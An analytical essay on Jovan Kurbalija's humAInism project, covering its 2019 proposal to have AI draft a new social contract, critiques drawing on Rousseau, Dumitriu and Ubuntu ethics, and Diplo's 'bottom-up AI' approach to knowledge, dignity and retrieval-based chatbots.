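# Jovan Kurbalija's humAInism project and his human-centred philosophy of AI

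## The humAInism project and the idea of a new social contract

HumAInism is a project on artificial intelligence and human values that Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat based in Geneva, presented in November 2019. Its boldest proposal was to give AI systems as much human knowledge as possible and have them outline a "new social contract", a basic agreement on how people, institutions and technology should coexist in the digital age. The name has since come to cover the wider AI work of DiploFoundation (Diplo), the non-profit Kurbalija directs, which trains diplomats and works on digital policy. It also refers to Kurbalija's philosophy of AI, in which human knowledge, dignity and imperfection matter more than efficiency.

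Kurbalija is a lawyer by training and came to AI through law. In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *WS #78 Intelligent machines and society* (2024), he recalls writing a master's thesis in 1992 on international law and expert systems, which were programs built from explicit rules such as "if a state has breached this obligation, then that consequence follows". In the same year he set up a unit for information technology and diplomacy at an academy in Malta. It became DiploFoundation in 2002, according to the author's note to his *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. By 2020 Diplo's courses had 547 participants from 132 countries. Kurbalija also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for digital policy debate. *Jovan Kurbalija*, his biography on Diplo's news and analysis site Digital Watch, lists a seat on the United Nations Working Group on Internet Governance (2004–2005)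 and a post as special adviser to the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum (2006–2010). His most senior role was leading, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India, the secretariat of a panel that the Secretary-General convened in July 2018, as the United Nations' page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* confirms. The panel delivered its report in June 2019, with a set of recommendations on human rights and human agency, and Kurbalija presented humAInism five months later.

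### The plan of November 2019

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. Kurbalija presented the project in a one-hour session at the Berlin meeting on 27 November 2019. His Diplo colleague Andrej Škrinjarić wrote Digital Watch's account of the session, *HumAInism project* (2019).

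Kurbalija complained that people talked about AI as either a utopia or a catastrophe. Such views grow out of personal values, and he wanted people to bring their values to the discussion, but he thought the quarrel between the two camps dominated it and added confusion. He proposed using AI itself in the discussion to help people make more reasonable decisions.

The project had two pillars. One was to use AI as a tool for managing the complexity of AI policy, while people kept the final decisions. This is a modest aim, and few would object to software that helps officials work through overlapping rules. The other was the drafting experiment, which meant feeding AI as much human knowledge as possible and seeing what guidelines, or new social contract, it would suggest.

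A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its output fits the examples it is given. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word, and it can then produce text of its own. When someone asks such a model for a social contract, it composes one from patterns in its training texts. Whoever chooses those texts therefore makes many of the decisions that a drafting committee would otherwise make.

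Digital Watch describes the material for the neural networks as the most important and most challenging part of the experiment, because people have never written down much of what they know and many cultures rely on oral traditions. Diplo planned to find partners who would put oral knowledge into writing and make sure the final output reflected it. The official launch was planned for the first quarter of 2020. In an initial stage of about six months, technology companies would feed the material into neural networks, and social scientists would hold practical philosophical discussions of the resulting formulations.

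Kurbalija ended the session by asking his listeners to fill in an online survey and name the three books they thought most useful for the purpose. This was an easy way to avoid leaving the selection to a few staff. But people who attend an IGF session in Berlin are hardly representative of humanity, and asking for books favours the written cultures that the work on oral traditions was supposed to balance. A few hundred titles also have little effect on a model that has already learned from a large part of the web unless engineers give them extra weight, and people must decide how much.

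The audience pressed him on this point, asking how the project would stay objective about its material. Kurbalija answered that nobody can achieve universal objectivity and that the project would rely on transparency and explainability instead. His answer is honest but incomplete. A public list of sources lets critics see what is missing, but it does not settle who may add to the list or how to weigh a proverb against a treatise. Other listeners asked what would happen if the project did not produce the desired outcome. He agreed that this could happen but said the process would still be useful because it would clarify many issues and show how capable AI was. The experiment could hardly fail by that standard, which suits a learning exercise better than a search for rules that people should live by.

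### Rousseau, Hobbes and control over data

"Social contract" is an old term in political philosophy for the idea that people should obey a government because they have agreed, or can be taken to have agreed, to the arrangement. It therefore means more than a good set of guidelines. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people hand over their natural rights to a sovereign in return for safety, and citizens then have little left to do except obey.

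Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a native of Geneva, asks for much more in *The Social Contract* (1762). Digital Watch's *Birth of Jean-Jacques Rousseau* explains that his contract represents the general will of the citizens around a few key principles and is not a paper that each of them signs. At its core is a process in which citizens regularly take part in public debate and decisions, rather than just voting occasionally, and they have to keep learning how to be citizens.

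According to the same unsigned page, which refers readers to a study by Kurbalija on Geneva and technology, Rousseau held that sovereignty stays with individuals and not with the state. Governments today usually use "digital sovereignty" to mean state control of networks and data. If Rousseau is right, the page concludes, digital sovereignty should instead start from a person's right to control their own data and digital assets.

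The step from Rousseau to a personal right to control data is attractive but too quick. Rousseau's sovereign is the people acting together as a body, and in *The Social Contract* each member gives himself and all his rights to the whole community. This most directly implies that citizens should decide together, by law, what anyone may do with data, and such a law might well limit what individuals can keep or sell. A personal right of control is closer to John Locke's view that government exists to protect what people already own. Kurbalija can still defend the right on other grounds, as he later tries to do with arguments about knowledge and dignity. Rousseau gives him stronger support for the idea that a digital order needs citizens who take part in making it.

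### What authority would a machine's draft have?

That point is a problem for the drafting experiment. For both Hobbes and Rousseau, a contract binds people because they have agreed to it, and nobody agrees to anything when a neural network produces a text. Rousseau remarks that even the strongest man cannot stay master unless he turns his power into right and other people's obedience into duty. Similarly, however intelligent the system is, a superb draft gives readers a reason to consider it but doesn't oblige them to follow it.

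Kurbalija has a reasonable defence against the charge that machine authorship is a fatal flaw. Under his plan, AI would only "suggest", and people would make the final decisions. A drafter does not need authority, because a constitution written by clerks and committees becomes binding when a people adopts it. A text written by a machine could in principle become binding in the same way.

The plan's stages ran from technology companies to social scientists, but it included no stage at which the people covered by the contract could amend, refuse or adopt it. Rousseau would also worry about the lack of public debate, which he saw as part of the contract. Citizens who only approve a finished text miss most of what he thought made them free. Whoever writes the draft also sets the agenda, since later discussion tends to focus on its wording.

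Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, presented another contract, his Contract for the Web, on the preliminary day of the same forum, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Launch of the Contract for the Web* (2019). People wrote it, and its backers invited governments, companies and individuals to endorse it. Voluntary endorsement is far from the consent of the governed, but it is at least an act of agreement, and the endorsers can be counted.

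A more modest reading of humAInism avoids most of these objections. People might use an AI draft to see what a given body of writings implies when a machine condenses it, and then argue over the result. The draft would then be a discussion paper, for which "social contract" is rather a grand name. Kurbalija's remark that the process would be worthwhile whatever it produced fits this reading well.

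### Dumitriu's reply

Kurbalija's colleague Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and senior fellow of Diplo who had been the Council of Europe's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, replied in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*, published on Diplo's blog on 21 July 2020. (The text gives no year, but DiploFoundation's *DiploCircle Magazine* (2021) reprints it among the blog posts of 2020.) He calls the initiative wise and his own reaction amateurish, but doubts that a social contract is the right place to start and argues that the human condition needs redefining first.

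Kurbalija argues that when people treat AI as the future of humanity, they agree to hand over some specifically human functions to more competent algorithms, and those functions then fall idle because nobody exercises them. His candidates include learning languages, knowing the multiplication table, memorising anything, finding one's way (he once noticed someone using GPS to look for the toilets in an airport) and even choosing a bride. He concludes that before settling the terms on which humans and machines live together, we should ask what sort of human being will be there to accept them.

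He also foresees a split between a minority of coders, whose minds keep working, and a majority of users who depend on them. If coders write smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, "we may not need philosophers to write social contracts". He warns of a new totalitarianism. He assumes that programming in good faith can prevent a rebellion of the machines, but he fears abuse by the people who hold the new power. He proposes studying the dangers of a technology before advertising its benefits, the reverse of the usual order.

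Dumitriu offers anecdotes, which don't measure a loss of ability. People also gave up feats of memory when they learned to write, and few would say they were worse off for it. His argument is stronger as a point about consent. A contract needs parties who can understand and weigh its terms, so a society that had lost the habit of doing so could sign one without really agreeing to it. Keeping certain abilities in use could be one of the contract's terms, though Dumitriu supposes that this has to come first.

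In a January 2026 webinar, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), the moderator named "vibe coding", the use of ordinary language to generate computer code, as one of the key terms of the previous year. When users can get a program by describing it, knowing how to write code gives coders less power. The dependence on coders that troubled Dumitriu has become dependence on whoever owns the models.

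### What became of the project

The first stage was planned for roughly the first half of 2020, when the pandemic arrived. Kurbalija's introduction to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes how Diplo turned to helping international organisations and diplomatic services meet online, and does not mention humAInism. It is plausible that the pandemic displaced the experiment, but this is a guess. No AI-drafted social contract from the project has come to light, though Diplo may have produced drafts that it never published or that it published somewhere obscure.

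The closest Diplo came to showing a drafting machine in public was IQ'whalo, an art installation by Vladimir Veljašević, Diplo's chief artist and a professor at the University of Belgrade. It first appeared at the same Berlin forum. It used to be a coffee maker, and its name plays on "kuvalo", a word for one. According to Digital Watch's *AI and Art*, it uses a large language model to generate text from policy papers and meeting transcripts. Veljašević avoided giving it a human form.

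By October 2023, when the Internet Governance Forum met in Kyoto, Kurbalija was using the name humAInism for something broader. He told his audience that the project approached AI through technology, diplomacy, governance, linguistics and art, and that they could start from any of these, but he would start from philosophy. (The forum's published captions, which contain many errors, print "humanism project".) The social contract came up again when a Brazilian listener asked about unemployment caused by chatbots and automation. Kurbalija replied that a job was more than an income, because people had always realised their potential and their dignity through work. He called the question "a social contract discussion of utmost relevance" and admitted that he had no answers.

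In 2019 the social contract was a text that a machine might draft. Four years later it meant a debate, prompted by AI, that people need to have among themselves about work and dignity. The later version is less striking but easier to defend, and it is much closer to Rousseau's.

DiploFoundation has kept extending the label to more of its work. A copy of its humAInism page groups AI governance, AI diplomacy and Diplo's own AI system under the name, and lists four videos titled "Define humAInism", which suggests that the word still needed defining. Njegić and Đajić's *Humainising Humans*, a set of Diplo training slides, uses a variant of the label for an introduction to language models and prompt writing. The more modest half of the 2019 plan, using AI to help with policy texts, continues in the tools Diplo has built since.

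### Digital humanism and human-centred AI

HumAInism is easily confused with "digital humanism", a movement that began in Vienna in May 2019, half a year before Kurbalija's presentation. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, traces the movement to a conference at the Vienna University of Technology, where participants drafted the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. The manifesto lists 31 academic authors and eleven core principles, and more than a thousand experts and organisations have signed it. It calls for stricter regulation of technology monopolies and holds that computers should support, not replace, human decisions that affect people. The movement is still active. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* page lists lectures in March 2026 and a summer school in July.

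Kurbalija would agree with most of this, and the two projects share a concern for dignity. But the Viennese wrote their own principles and then collected signatures, while Kurbalija wanted to see what a machine would propose. The Viennese also place their manifesto in the tradition of the European Enlightenment, and Prem reports the familiar criticism that humanism has been predominantly male, white and colonial. Kurbalija's plan to include oral traditions was, among other things, a way to answer that criticism, at least on paper.

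"Human-centred AI" usually refers to a design approach in which developers build a system around the needs and abilities of its users. A hospital could follow this approach when choosing software without considering what society owes to the people whose jobs the software changes. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) argues that AI can only be human-centred, because it is always a relationship in which artefacts appear to do human cognitive labour. She sorts these relationships into harmful displacement, beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement, and one of her examples, the abacus and mental arithmetic, is close to Dumitriu's multiplication table. If she is right, calling a system human-centred gives very little information about it, and one has to ask which human labour it takes over and whether people are better or worse off as a result. Kurbalija's answer to the listener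 from Brazil addressed the same issue.

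## Ideas from many civilisations

In 2019 Kurbalija wanted a machine to work through as much human thought as possible. By October 2023 he had read some of it himself. He told his audience in Kyoto that AI had just gone through a winter of excitement about ChatGPT, a spring of metaphors, a summer of reflections and an autumn of clarity. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, he had set out that summer to "recycle ideas", asking what older thinkers would tell us about knowledge, ethics, individuals and communities if they could see AI.

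Kurbalija was linking earlier thinkers to the present long before ChatGPT. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Historical and Philosophical Tour* includes extracts from texts he wrote on Rousseau in 2012, Mary Shelley in 2016 and the naturalist Charles Bonnet in 2020, each for an anniversary. A writer marking an anniversary starts with the thinker, then looks for a link to the present and nearly always finds one. It therefore helps to ask whether a thinker provides an argument about AI, an analogy, or only an illustration of what Kurbalija already believes.

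### From Socrates to Vienna

Kurbalija asked what Socrates could teach us about prompting, the writing of instructions for a chatbot. The analogy is rather loose, because Socrates questioned people to find out whether they knew what they claimed to know, whereas most people who write prompts just want a usable answer. Kurbalija made better use of the Greeks later in the session, when he said that AI could revive inquiry-based education in schools, with students questioning the machine's answers and saying which are good and which are stupid. This argument is Socratic and has substance, because people understand a claim better once they have tested it.

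His next example was the spread of zero from India to Leonardo Fibonacci, who promoted Indian numerals in Italy in 1202. The captions don't capture the name of the person he mentioned between them, almost certainly al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century Baghdad mathematician who wrote about the numerals and whose name gave us the word "algorithm". The story illustrates that computing rests on the work of several civilisations. It does not show that AI should also take its ethics from several civilisations, because zero works the same way in every culture, while good advice about a subject such as marriage may vary.

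Kurbalija mentioned the great Chinese philosophers only in passing and cited no particular doctrine. LSE's *The polymathics of AI ethics* describes one he could have used. It explains that much of ancient Chinese philosophy stresses "knowing how", a practical knowledge that no language can fully express, over the "knowing that" of Western philosophy. But this doctrine is awkward for Kurbalija, because if a tradition's best knowledge lies in practice, writing it down for a machine will lose some of it.

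He also spoke of five thinkers who lived in Vienna between the two world wars and "set the stage for AI". The captions preserve the names of Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud, and describe a third who turned to probability in language, presumably Ludwig Wittgenstein. The later Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning generally lies in its use, and a language model learns words from how people use them. This is an analogy, because Wittgenstein meant use within shared human activities, not the statistics of word order.

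In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written after he had left Vienna, Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and that no central planner can collect it. The same reasoning casts doubt on a single giant model meant to contain every community's knowledge. It also casts some doubt on Kurbalija's remedy, because Hayek thought that much local knowledge could not be passed to a centre at all.

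### Calvin, Voltaire and Mary Shelley in Geneva

In his study *EspriTech de Genève*, Kurbalija asks why technology meets humanity in Geneva, and answers partly by pointing to a series of thinkers who lived there. The extract in Digital Watch's *Calvin settles in Geneva* comes closest to a full argument. It holds that Calvin's social thought rested on human agency and responsibility. His ideas reached America through Scotland and the Netherlands, and there the balance shifted towards the individual, most of all in Silicon Valley. Kurbalija suggests that Calvin's original idea could help restore the balance.

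Kurbalija takes his inspiration from Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. In a passage the extract quotes, Weber explains that he is considering Calvinism as it had developed by the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, not Calvin's personal views. Weber can therefore help to explain the individualism but not the earlier balance. Kurbalija relies on a study of Calvin's banking ethics, which called for help for the weak, to explain that balance. Calvin is also an odd choice to represent human agency, since he taught that no human effort can earn salvation. The extract acknowledges that critics still blame him for authoritarian rule and for banning dancing. The advice to combine freedom with responsibility is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Calvin.

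Voltaire is an illustration. Digital Watch's *Voltaire settles in Geneva* presents him as a champion of evidence, free thought and wide access to knowledge, and adds that we need critical debate today because so much public discussion is divided and full of false information. Few people would disagree, and none of them would need Voltaire to persuade them. (The page is careful enough to note that he never wrote the famous line about defending to the death your right to say it.)

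Voltaire condemned Calvin for his part in the burning of the theologian Michael Servetus at Geneva in 1553. Even the thinkers of one small city don't form a single "Western" tradition, and someone would still have to decide which of the two men a machine trained on both should follow.

Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* at a villa in Geneva in 1816. Kurbalija describes her as an enthusiast for science who also saw how people could misuse it. Digital Watch prints the two questions he draws from her: how far technology can go in affecting core human features, and whether there are ethical limits to its development. The analogy could extend beyond these questions. Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and runs away from it, and it turns violent after people reject it. The novel is at least as much about what a maker owes to his creation, and to the people it may harm, as about the limits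 of science. Developers who release a system and then disclaim what it does are in a similar position to Victor's.

Other entries in the study mainly present earlier ideas as origins of AI. According to the study, for example, Ferdinand de Saussure's linguistics "laid the basis" for modern AI. The weakest analogy is in Kurbalija's text on Bonnet, who studied how plants arrange their leaves. Kurbalija suggests that the pattern might inspire a search for a formula for dealing with AI, but it gives legislators no guidance on what to permit.

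### The Kenyan marriage

Kurbalija also draws a practical conclusion from this reading. In Kyoto he called for people to codify local traditions about family, knowledge, happiness and whatever else users ask a chatbot, since AI "cannot be designed only by European philosophical and thinking tradition". His reasoning has four steps:

1. People ask AI for advice on family, happiness and duty.
2. The advice carries the assumptions of the texts from which the system learned.
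3. Those texts are mostly Western.
4. People should therefore write down other traditions, and developers should build them into AI.

Kurbalija gave his best example in a session on 29 May 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How African knowledge and wisdom can inspire the development and governance* (2024). In Nairobi he had met a former student who had cheated on his wife and wanted to save the marriage. ChatGPT's advice was to take her to a counsellor. The man was sure she would refuse, so he called her brother, admitted that he had behaved badly and asked for help. The family intervened, and the couple are still married, with two children.

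Moctar Yedaly, a former Mauritanian minister and former head of the African Union's work on information technology, recognised the method at once. "We have our own algorithm," he said, explaining that people go to a brother, their parents or the village chief instead of paying a hundred dollars to talk on a sofa.

The story makes it easy to accept that people ask machines about such things. It also shows how advice can rest on unstated assumptions. Sending a couple to a counsellor makes sense if a marriage concerns only the couple, a neutral stranger is a better judge than a relative, and the couple can find and afford a counsellor. These assumptions may all hold in Zurich but not in a Kenyan village.

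But the student never tried the counsellor, so we don't know that the advice would have failed, and we don't know how much he told ChatGPT. A wife in Zurich might also refuse counselling and listen to her brother, and a friend in any country who had never met her might give the same poor advice. ChatGPT may have given poor advice because it lacked information about this family rather than because it lacked African philosophy. One could test this by giving the model all the facts, including the brother's standing in the family, and seeing whether it still recommends the counsellor.

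Yedaly added that if African children grow up on foreign content and "we all become Disney boys or girls", the chatbot's advice could be good for them. The student could reject the advice because he already knew his own customs, but his children might not be able to.

To show that AI models learn mostly from Western sources, Kurbalija cited a study, by then four or five years old, which found that people from Africa write only 5% of Wikipedia's content about Africa. That figure shows who writes the articles, not whose ideas they contain, and Wikipedia is only one of the sources models learn from. Yedaly had asked African experts why they didn't write for Wikipedia. One replied that his knowledge was the only thing he had to sell, so he couldn't afford to give it away.

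### Would more texts change the advice?

Like the book list of 2019, a modest collection of proverbs or recorded interviews would have little effect among everything else a model learns from. Developers can use such material more effectively by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by having the system look up relevant documents and give them to the model when a user asks a question. A system given an account of Kenyan family mediation would be very unlikely to overlook the brother.

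However, the advice to see a counsellor may come from a later stage of training rather than from Western books. In that stage, companies train chatbots to give answers that human raters approve of, and sending people to a professional is the cautious answer to almost any personal problem. If so, adding African texts would barely change the advice, and the company would have to change its idea of a good answer.

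LSE expects a model trained mainly on Western frameworks to judge a moral dilemma by rules and miss the intuitive wisdom that Asian traditions emphasise, and it says such differences can be measured. To measure the effect of adding a tradition's texts, researchers would give the same model the same dilemmas in several languages, with and without those texts, and compare its answers with those of people from that tradition's community. Kurbalija's story describes one exchange with a chatbot in 2024 or earlier, which can't replace such a comparison and is poor evidence about the models of December 2026. He has not shown that extra texts would help, though it is plausible that they would.

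Following a tradition may also mean using AI less rather than improving it. The brother could help because he knew the wife, had her trust and could come back the following week. A chatbot that had fully learned this custom would tell the student to call him instead. Segun (2024) argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* that the drive to bring AI into every part of life may endanger two values prized in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics. A community that agreed with Segun might not want its wisdom in a chatbot.

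### Who speaks for a tradition?

Kurbalija retells the husband's version of the marriage story, in which the wife doesn't speak. She may have been glad that her brother stepped in, or her relatives may have pressed her to forgive, but a counsellor would at least have had to ask her.

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) discusses a paper in which Mensah and van Wynsberghe use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu, the southern African family of ideas that a person is a person through other people. This matters for anyone recording a tradition, because a researcher who asks village chiefs how to settle a marital quarrel may record a different custom from one who asks the wives. If only the chiefs' account goes into an AI system, it gains an authority that it may not have in the village.

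Muhammadou Kah, Gambia's ambassador, told the 2024 session that people in different African settings may interpret the same behaviour differently. Another participant asked what an "African data set" could be when African countries barely exchange data. Kurbalija answered that knowledge mattered even more than data, which is reasonable but does not specify whose knowledge.

Kurbalija argued that including other traditions would enrich global AI. This leaves out cases where the traditions conflict. For example, a counsellor keeps an affair confidential, while family mediation works by telling the family about it, and an adviser cannot recommend both. For a private decision, a chatbot could describe both options and let the user choose, though its developers would still decide which traditions to mention and in what order. This does not work for rules that bind everybody, such as who must agree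 before a company uses personal data, which people have to settle politically.

### Is Ubuntu a buzzword?

Kurbalija draws on Ubuntu more than on any other non-European tradition. Diplo held an online debate on the subject on 2 May 2023, before the Kyoto session. The announcement, Diplo's *What Can We Learn About AI Ethics and Governance From Non-Western Thought?* (2023), contrasts Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with Ubuntu's "I am because we are". The contrast is misleading, because Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt and was not claiming that people become who they are without others.

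Afrika Techno Policy finds the same pattern in much of the literature. An author lists the familiar problems of AI and introduces Ubuntu as a source of care and solidarity, but does not explain what anyone should do differently. Nyamnjoh (2025), in *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, warns that such uncritical use risks tokenism. The May 2024 session is open to this criticism, because its opening statement went from "I am because we are" to algorithmic transparency and explainability, which ordinary Western guidelines already require.

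Yilma (2025) goes further in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, arguing that Ubuntu is too vague to show a developer what to build, that its meaning has varied by period and place, and that even its supporters place it mainly in southern Africa. He also examines the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and finds that only Benin's contains ideas close to Ubuntu, though the word never appears in it.

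His survey is weaker evidence than his conceptual points. He could include only countries with a strategy published in English, which left out Kenya and South Africa. He also reports that the drafters in Mauritius took Western policies as their benchmark and that Egypt, in its later charter, proudly follows the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Ubuntu's absence from such documents may mean that it matters little to African governments, but it may equally be a result of the Western dominance that Kurbalija complains about.

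Vagueness is a more serious charge, though "fairness" was also vague until people worked out what it required in particular cases. The best reply to the critics is to do the same for Ubuntu, and Afrika Techno Policy gives an example. The usual model of privacy lets each person consent to the use of their own data. If people exist through their relationships, individual consent is not enough, because information about one person is also information about others. When the Kenyan student typed his troubles into ChatGPT, he also revealed his wife's, and nobody asked for her consent. A relational rule would require some collective oversight of such data. Ubuntu leads to a different decision here than the usual model does, although Afrika Techno Policy notes that feminist ethics can lead to the same result.

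Agbenonwossi (2025) attempts this kind of work for African institutions in *Decolonizing Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a master's dissertation in which he thanks Kurbalija for his guidance. He concedes that policymakers often cite Ubuntu without developing its implications for technology, and he offers principles to be adapted to each setting instead of one model for the whole continent. This approach is a better answer than the slogans to the complaint that Africa is too diverse for a single ethic.

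Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, makes a different objection. He argues that AI ethics treats cultures as fixed, either as sealed moral systems or as differences to fit into a universal scheme, when they change through contact. He wants people from different cultures to work out shared values together from the start. As evidence, he cites a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world, which agree to a notable degree on values such as fairness, transparency and dignity. He sees this agreement as a sign of dialogue, but Yilma's account of how African governments borrowed from the OECD suggests that some of it is just copying.

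Kurbalija can accept most of Younas's point. His own story of zero describes how three civilisations developed an idea in turn, and he remarked in 2024 that the Balkans, where he comes from, face the same loss of language and tradition as Africa. His call to codify traditions fits Younas's point less well. A written record describes a custom as it was at the time of the interview, but the people who live by it keep changing it. A community would need to be able to keep correcting what a machine has learned about it.

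## Knowledge, dignity and bottom-up AI

A community needs some control over a machine to keep correcting what the machine has learned about it. To provide that control, Kurbalija proposes "bottom-up AI", in which a person, community or institution builds a system from its own knowledge and keeps control of it. He bases the proposal on a distinction between data and knowledge.

In the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, Kurbalija complained that people talk about protecting data when "data is just ingredients". By knowledge he means the insights and reflections that people form when they talk, work and learn together. He gives no stricter definition, but by this one a patient's temperature chart is data, and a nurse's sense that the patient is about to get worse is knowledge.

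### A meeting and its summary

Kurbalija's example was the webinar itself. If somebody had switched on an AI summariser, he said, it was capturing "insights, reflections, some possible wisdom".

A meeting summariser transcribes speech and then shortens the transcript. Both texts contain people's claims and reasons, so Kurbalija is right that they hold more than a log of who joined and when. They don't contain the judgement a speaker would use to answer a new question, although a model trained on hundreds of hours of her meetings might imitate it fairly well. A single summary gives away little, but summaries could add up to a lot over years.

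The company's use of the text also matters. In August 2023, after users protested, Zoom changed its terms to say that it would not train AI models on customers' audio, video or chats. If a company keeps such a promise, its summariser processes people's knowledge without absorbing it. Kurbalija's example shows what a company could take, but one has to read the contract to find out whether it does.

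Running the tool locally would not remove every problem. Digital Watch's *AI bots are taking your meetings for you* reports that some workers think constant recording suppresses honest conversation, and a nervous employee may say just as little when her employer owns the server. The article also reports that lawyers worry about people using these bots without full consent.

### The argument in four steps

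Kurbalija's case against the commercial model is spread over several talks. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Knowledge defines people's identity and dignity.
2. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, are absorbing that knowledge into their AI systems.
3. People who lose control of their knowledge lose the power to choose.
4. People should therefore keep their knowledge in systems of their own and decide what to share.

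The first step is plausible in an everyday sense, since a midwife's know-how is part of who she is. But it doesn't explain why she is worse off when somebody copies that know-how.

There is good evidence for the second step. In a December 2024 session transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija said that people train ChatGPT when they talk to it. Whether they do depends on the type of account and its settings, but companies have also trained their models on an enormous amount of published writing. Timcke describes the economic effect in *The Enclosure of the Mind*. Lawyers, accountants and engineers used to have bargaining power because employers could not separate expertise from the people who had it. AI makes the expertise portable, so firms can rent it instead of hiring those people.

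The third step is the weakest. A historian who publishes all her research gives it to everyone, including AI companies, and can still choose what to think and do. She would lose that power if she forgot how to do research, which is Dumitriu's worry, or if she could not work without a tool that only one company sold. Both dangers are real, but they come from dependence, and a company can make people dependent without capturing any of their knowledge.

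A local system cannot take back what companies have already copied, but it can give people an alternative when a company raises its prices or changes its product. The case for local systems is therefore stronger as a remedy for dependence on these companies than for their capture of knowledge.

### From techno-feudalism to techno-slavery

Some writers call the present economy "techno-feudalism" because people depend on digital platforms much as peasants depended on lords. Information for Practice's book description of *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism* sums up the feudal logic as "rent, dispossession, and personal domination". But Morozov mocks the term's popularity in *Critique of Neofeudal Reason* and argues that the technology giants are still capitalist firms.

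When the moderator raised the term in January 2026, Kurbalija went further and warned of "techno-slavery". Peasants at least had some agency, he said, whereas people who pass all their knowledge to big systems could lose the right to make choices and respect for their dignity. He added that he did not want to be alarmist. (He also put the number of people in traditional forms of slavery at about 60 million. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated about 50 million for 2021.)

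The comparison is weak. An enslaved person cannot leave, and somebody else controls her body and her work. Someone who explains her trade to a chatbot can stop at any time and still knows the trade afterwards. Economists call knowledge "non-rival" because one person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else. A peasant loses his field when a lord takes it, but he keeps all his knowledge of the weather when a company copies it.

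He can lose the advantage of being one of the few who know. A translator whose work helped train a model still translates as well as before, but her clients may pay her less. This is why the expert who spoke to Yedaly would not write for Wikipedia for free. Craftsmen suffered the same loss when factories adopted their methods. It was a serious loss, but calling it slavery makes it easier to dismiss. The word would be more accurate if people had also stopped using their own judgement and had no other supplier, though even then they would be more like Kurbalija's peasants than slaves.

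### The farmers, the fish and Wikipedia

Kurbalija's examples of unfairness are more convincing. In Digital Watch's *How African knowledge and wisdom can inspire the development* (2024), he describes a well-intentioned NGO that interviewed farmers in an East African country about how they deal with weather and land. The NGO transcribed the answers and shared them as a public good, including with big technology companies. Kurbalija did not object to the farmers contributing to the public good, but he wanted the record to credit them.

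The farmers still have their knowledge, but companies may profit from it without paying or crediting them. Credit is a modest demand, since a name in a database would not bring a farmer any share of the profits, and some farmers might prefer to stay anonymous. Kurbalija doesn't say what the NGO told the farmers before the interviews, which matters at least as much.

He also retold a fable he had heard from an African participant at an event on open data. A shark tells a small fish that they are equal and offers to prove it. First the fish will open its mouth to swallow the shark, and then the shark will open its mouth to swallow the fish. Open data gives everyone the same right to use it, but a company with a data centre gains far more from that right than a village does. Kurbalija said in Kyoto that he believed in publishing everything under Creative Commons, a set of licences for free sharing,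 but was very nervous about contributing it to OpenAI or Google.

His third example was a claim that Africans write 5% of Wikipedia's content about Africa. He named no study, and none from around 2019 with that result has been found. Graham, Straumann and Hogan mapped where Wikipedia edits come from in *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (2015) and also found a large imbalance, but their paper is too old to be the study he described. The percentage would depend on whether researchers count articles, edits or words, and on how they work out where an editor lives, so it is safer to take it as a sign of a large gap than as a measurement. Ambassador Kah responded that Africans should write more, because "nobody stops us from doing that".

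The Wikipedia and farmers examples raise opposite concerns. In the first, Kurbalija complains that too little African knowledge is public, and in the second, that companies benefit once it is. If every community kept its knowledge to itself, the chatbots that most people use would have even less information about Kenyan marriages. He answers that people should own their knowledge first and then share it by choice. That works for anyone with bargaining power, such as the owner of an archive that a company wants. A single farmer has little, though a cooperative might have some.

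### How Diplo's system works

Kurbalija designed Diplo's method for teaching about twenty years ago, before today's language models, because he likes to highlight passages and write in the margin. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, he explained it in Kyoto with a live demonstration.

A member of Diplo's staff highlights a passage, for example in an article about the Middle East, and asks a colleague what she thinks of the argument. The colleague replies beside the text. Their annotations record what two informed readers thought important and why. Diplo's staff label data this way in the course of teaching and research, whereas companies pay people to do it as a separate job.

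The notes then go into a knowledge graph, a network that records how people, statements and topics are connected. It might link the highlighted paragraph to both colleagues and to a speech with a similar argument. Diplo has also processed United Nations speeches, and Kurbalija was surprised to find Bangladesh and Slovakia close to each other on climate change.

The language model comes next. In 2023, Kurbalija mentioned Meta's Llama and the Emirati Falcon, which anyone can download and run, and in December 2024 he said that everything Diplo used was open source. The model answers from passages that the software looks up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Students on Diplo's AI apprenticeship course build chatbots this way. Lamprecht explains in *Part 3* that they choose a subject they know well enough to check the answers, upload texts, write instructions and pick a model,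 which they can later swap "at the click of a mouse".

Finally, the answer lists its sources. When Kurbalija asked the system about AI governance in 2024, it named the speakers and sessions it had drawn on and linked to the transcripts. He argued that OpenAI and Google could do the same. He is right about documents that the software has looked up, and commercial chatbots now often link to web pages. But models, including Diplo's open ones, also rely on their training, which blends a vast number of texts into their weights. This makes it much harder to say which authors deserve credit for a particular sentence.

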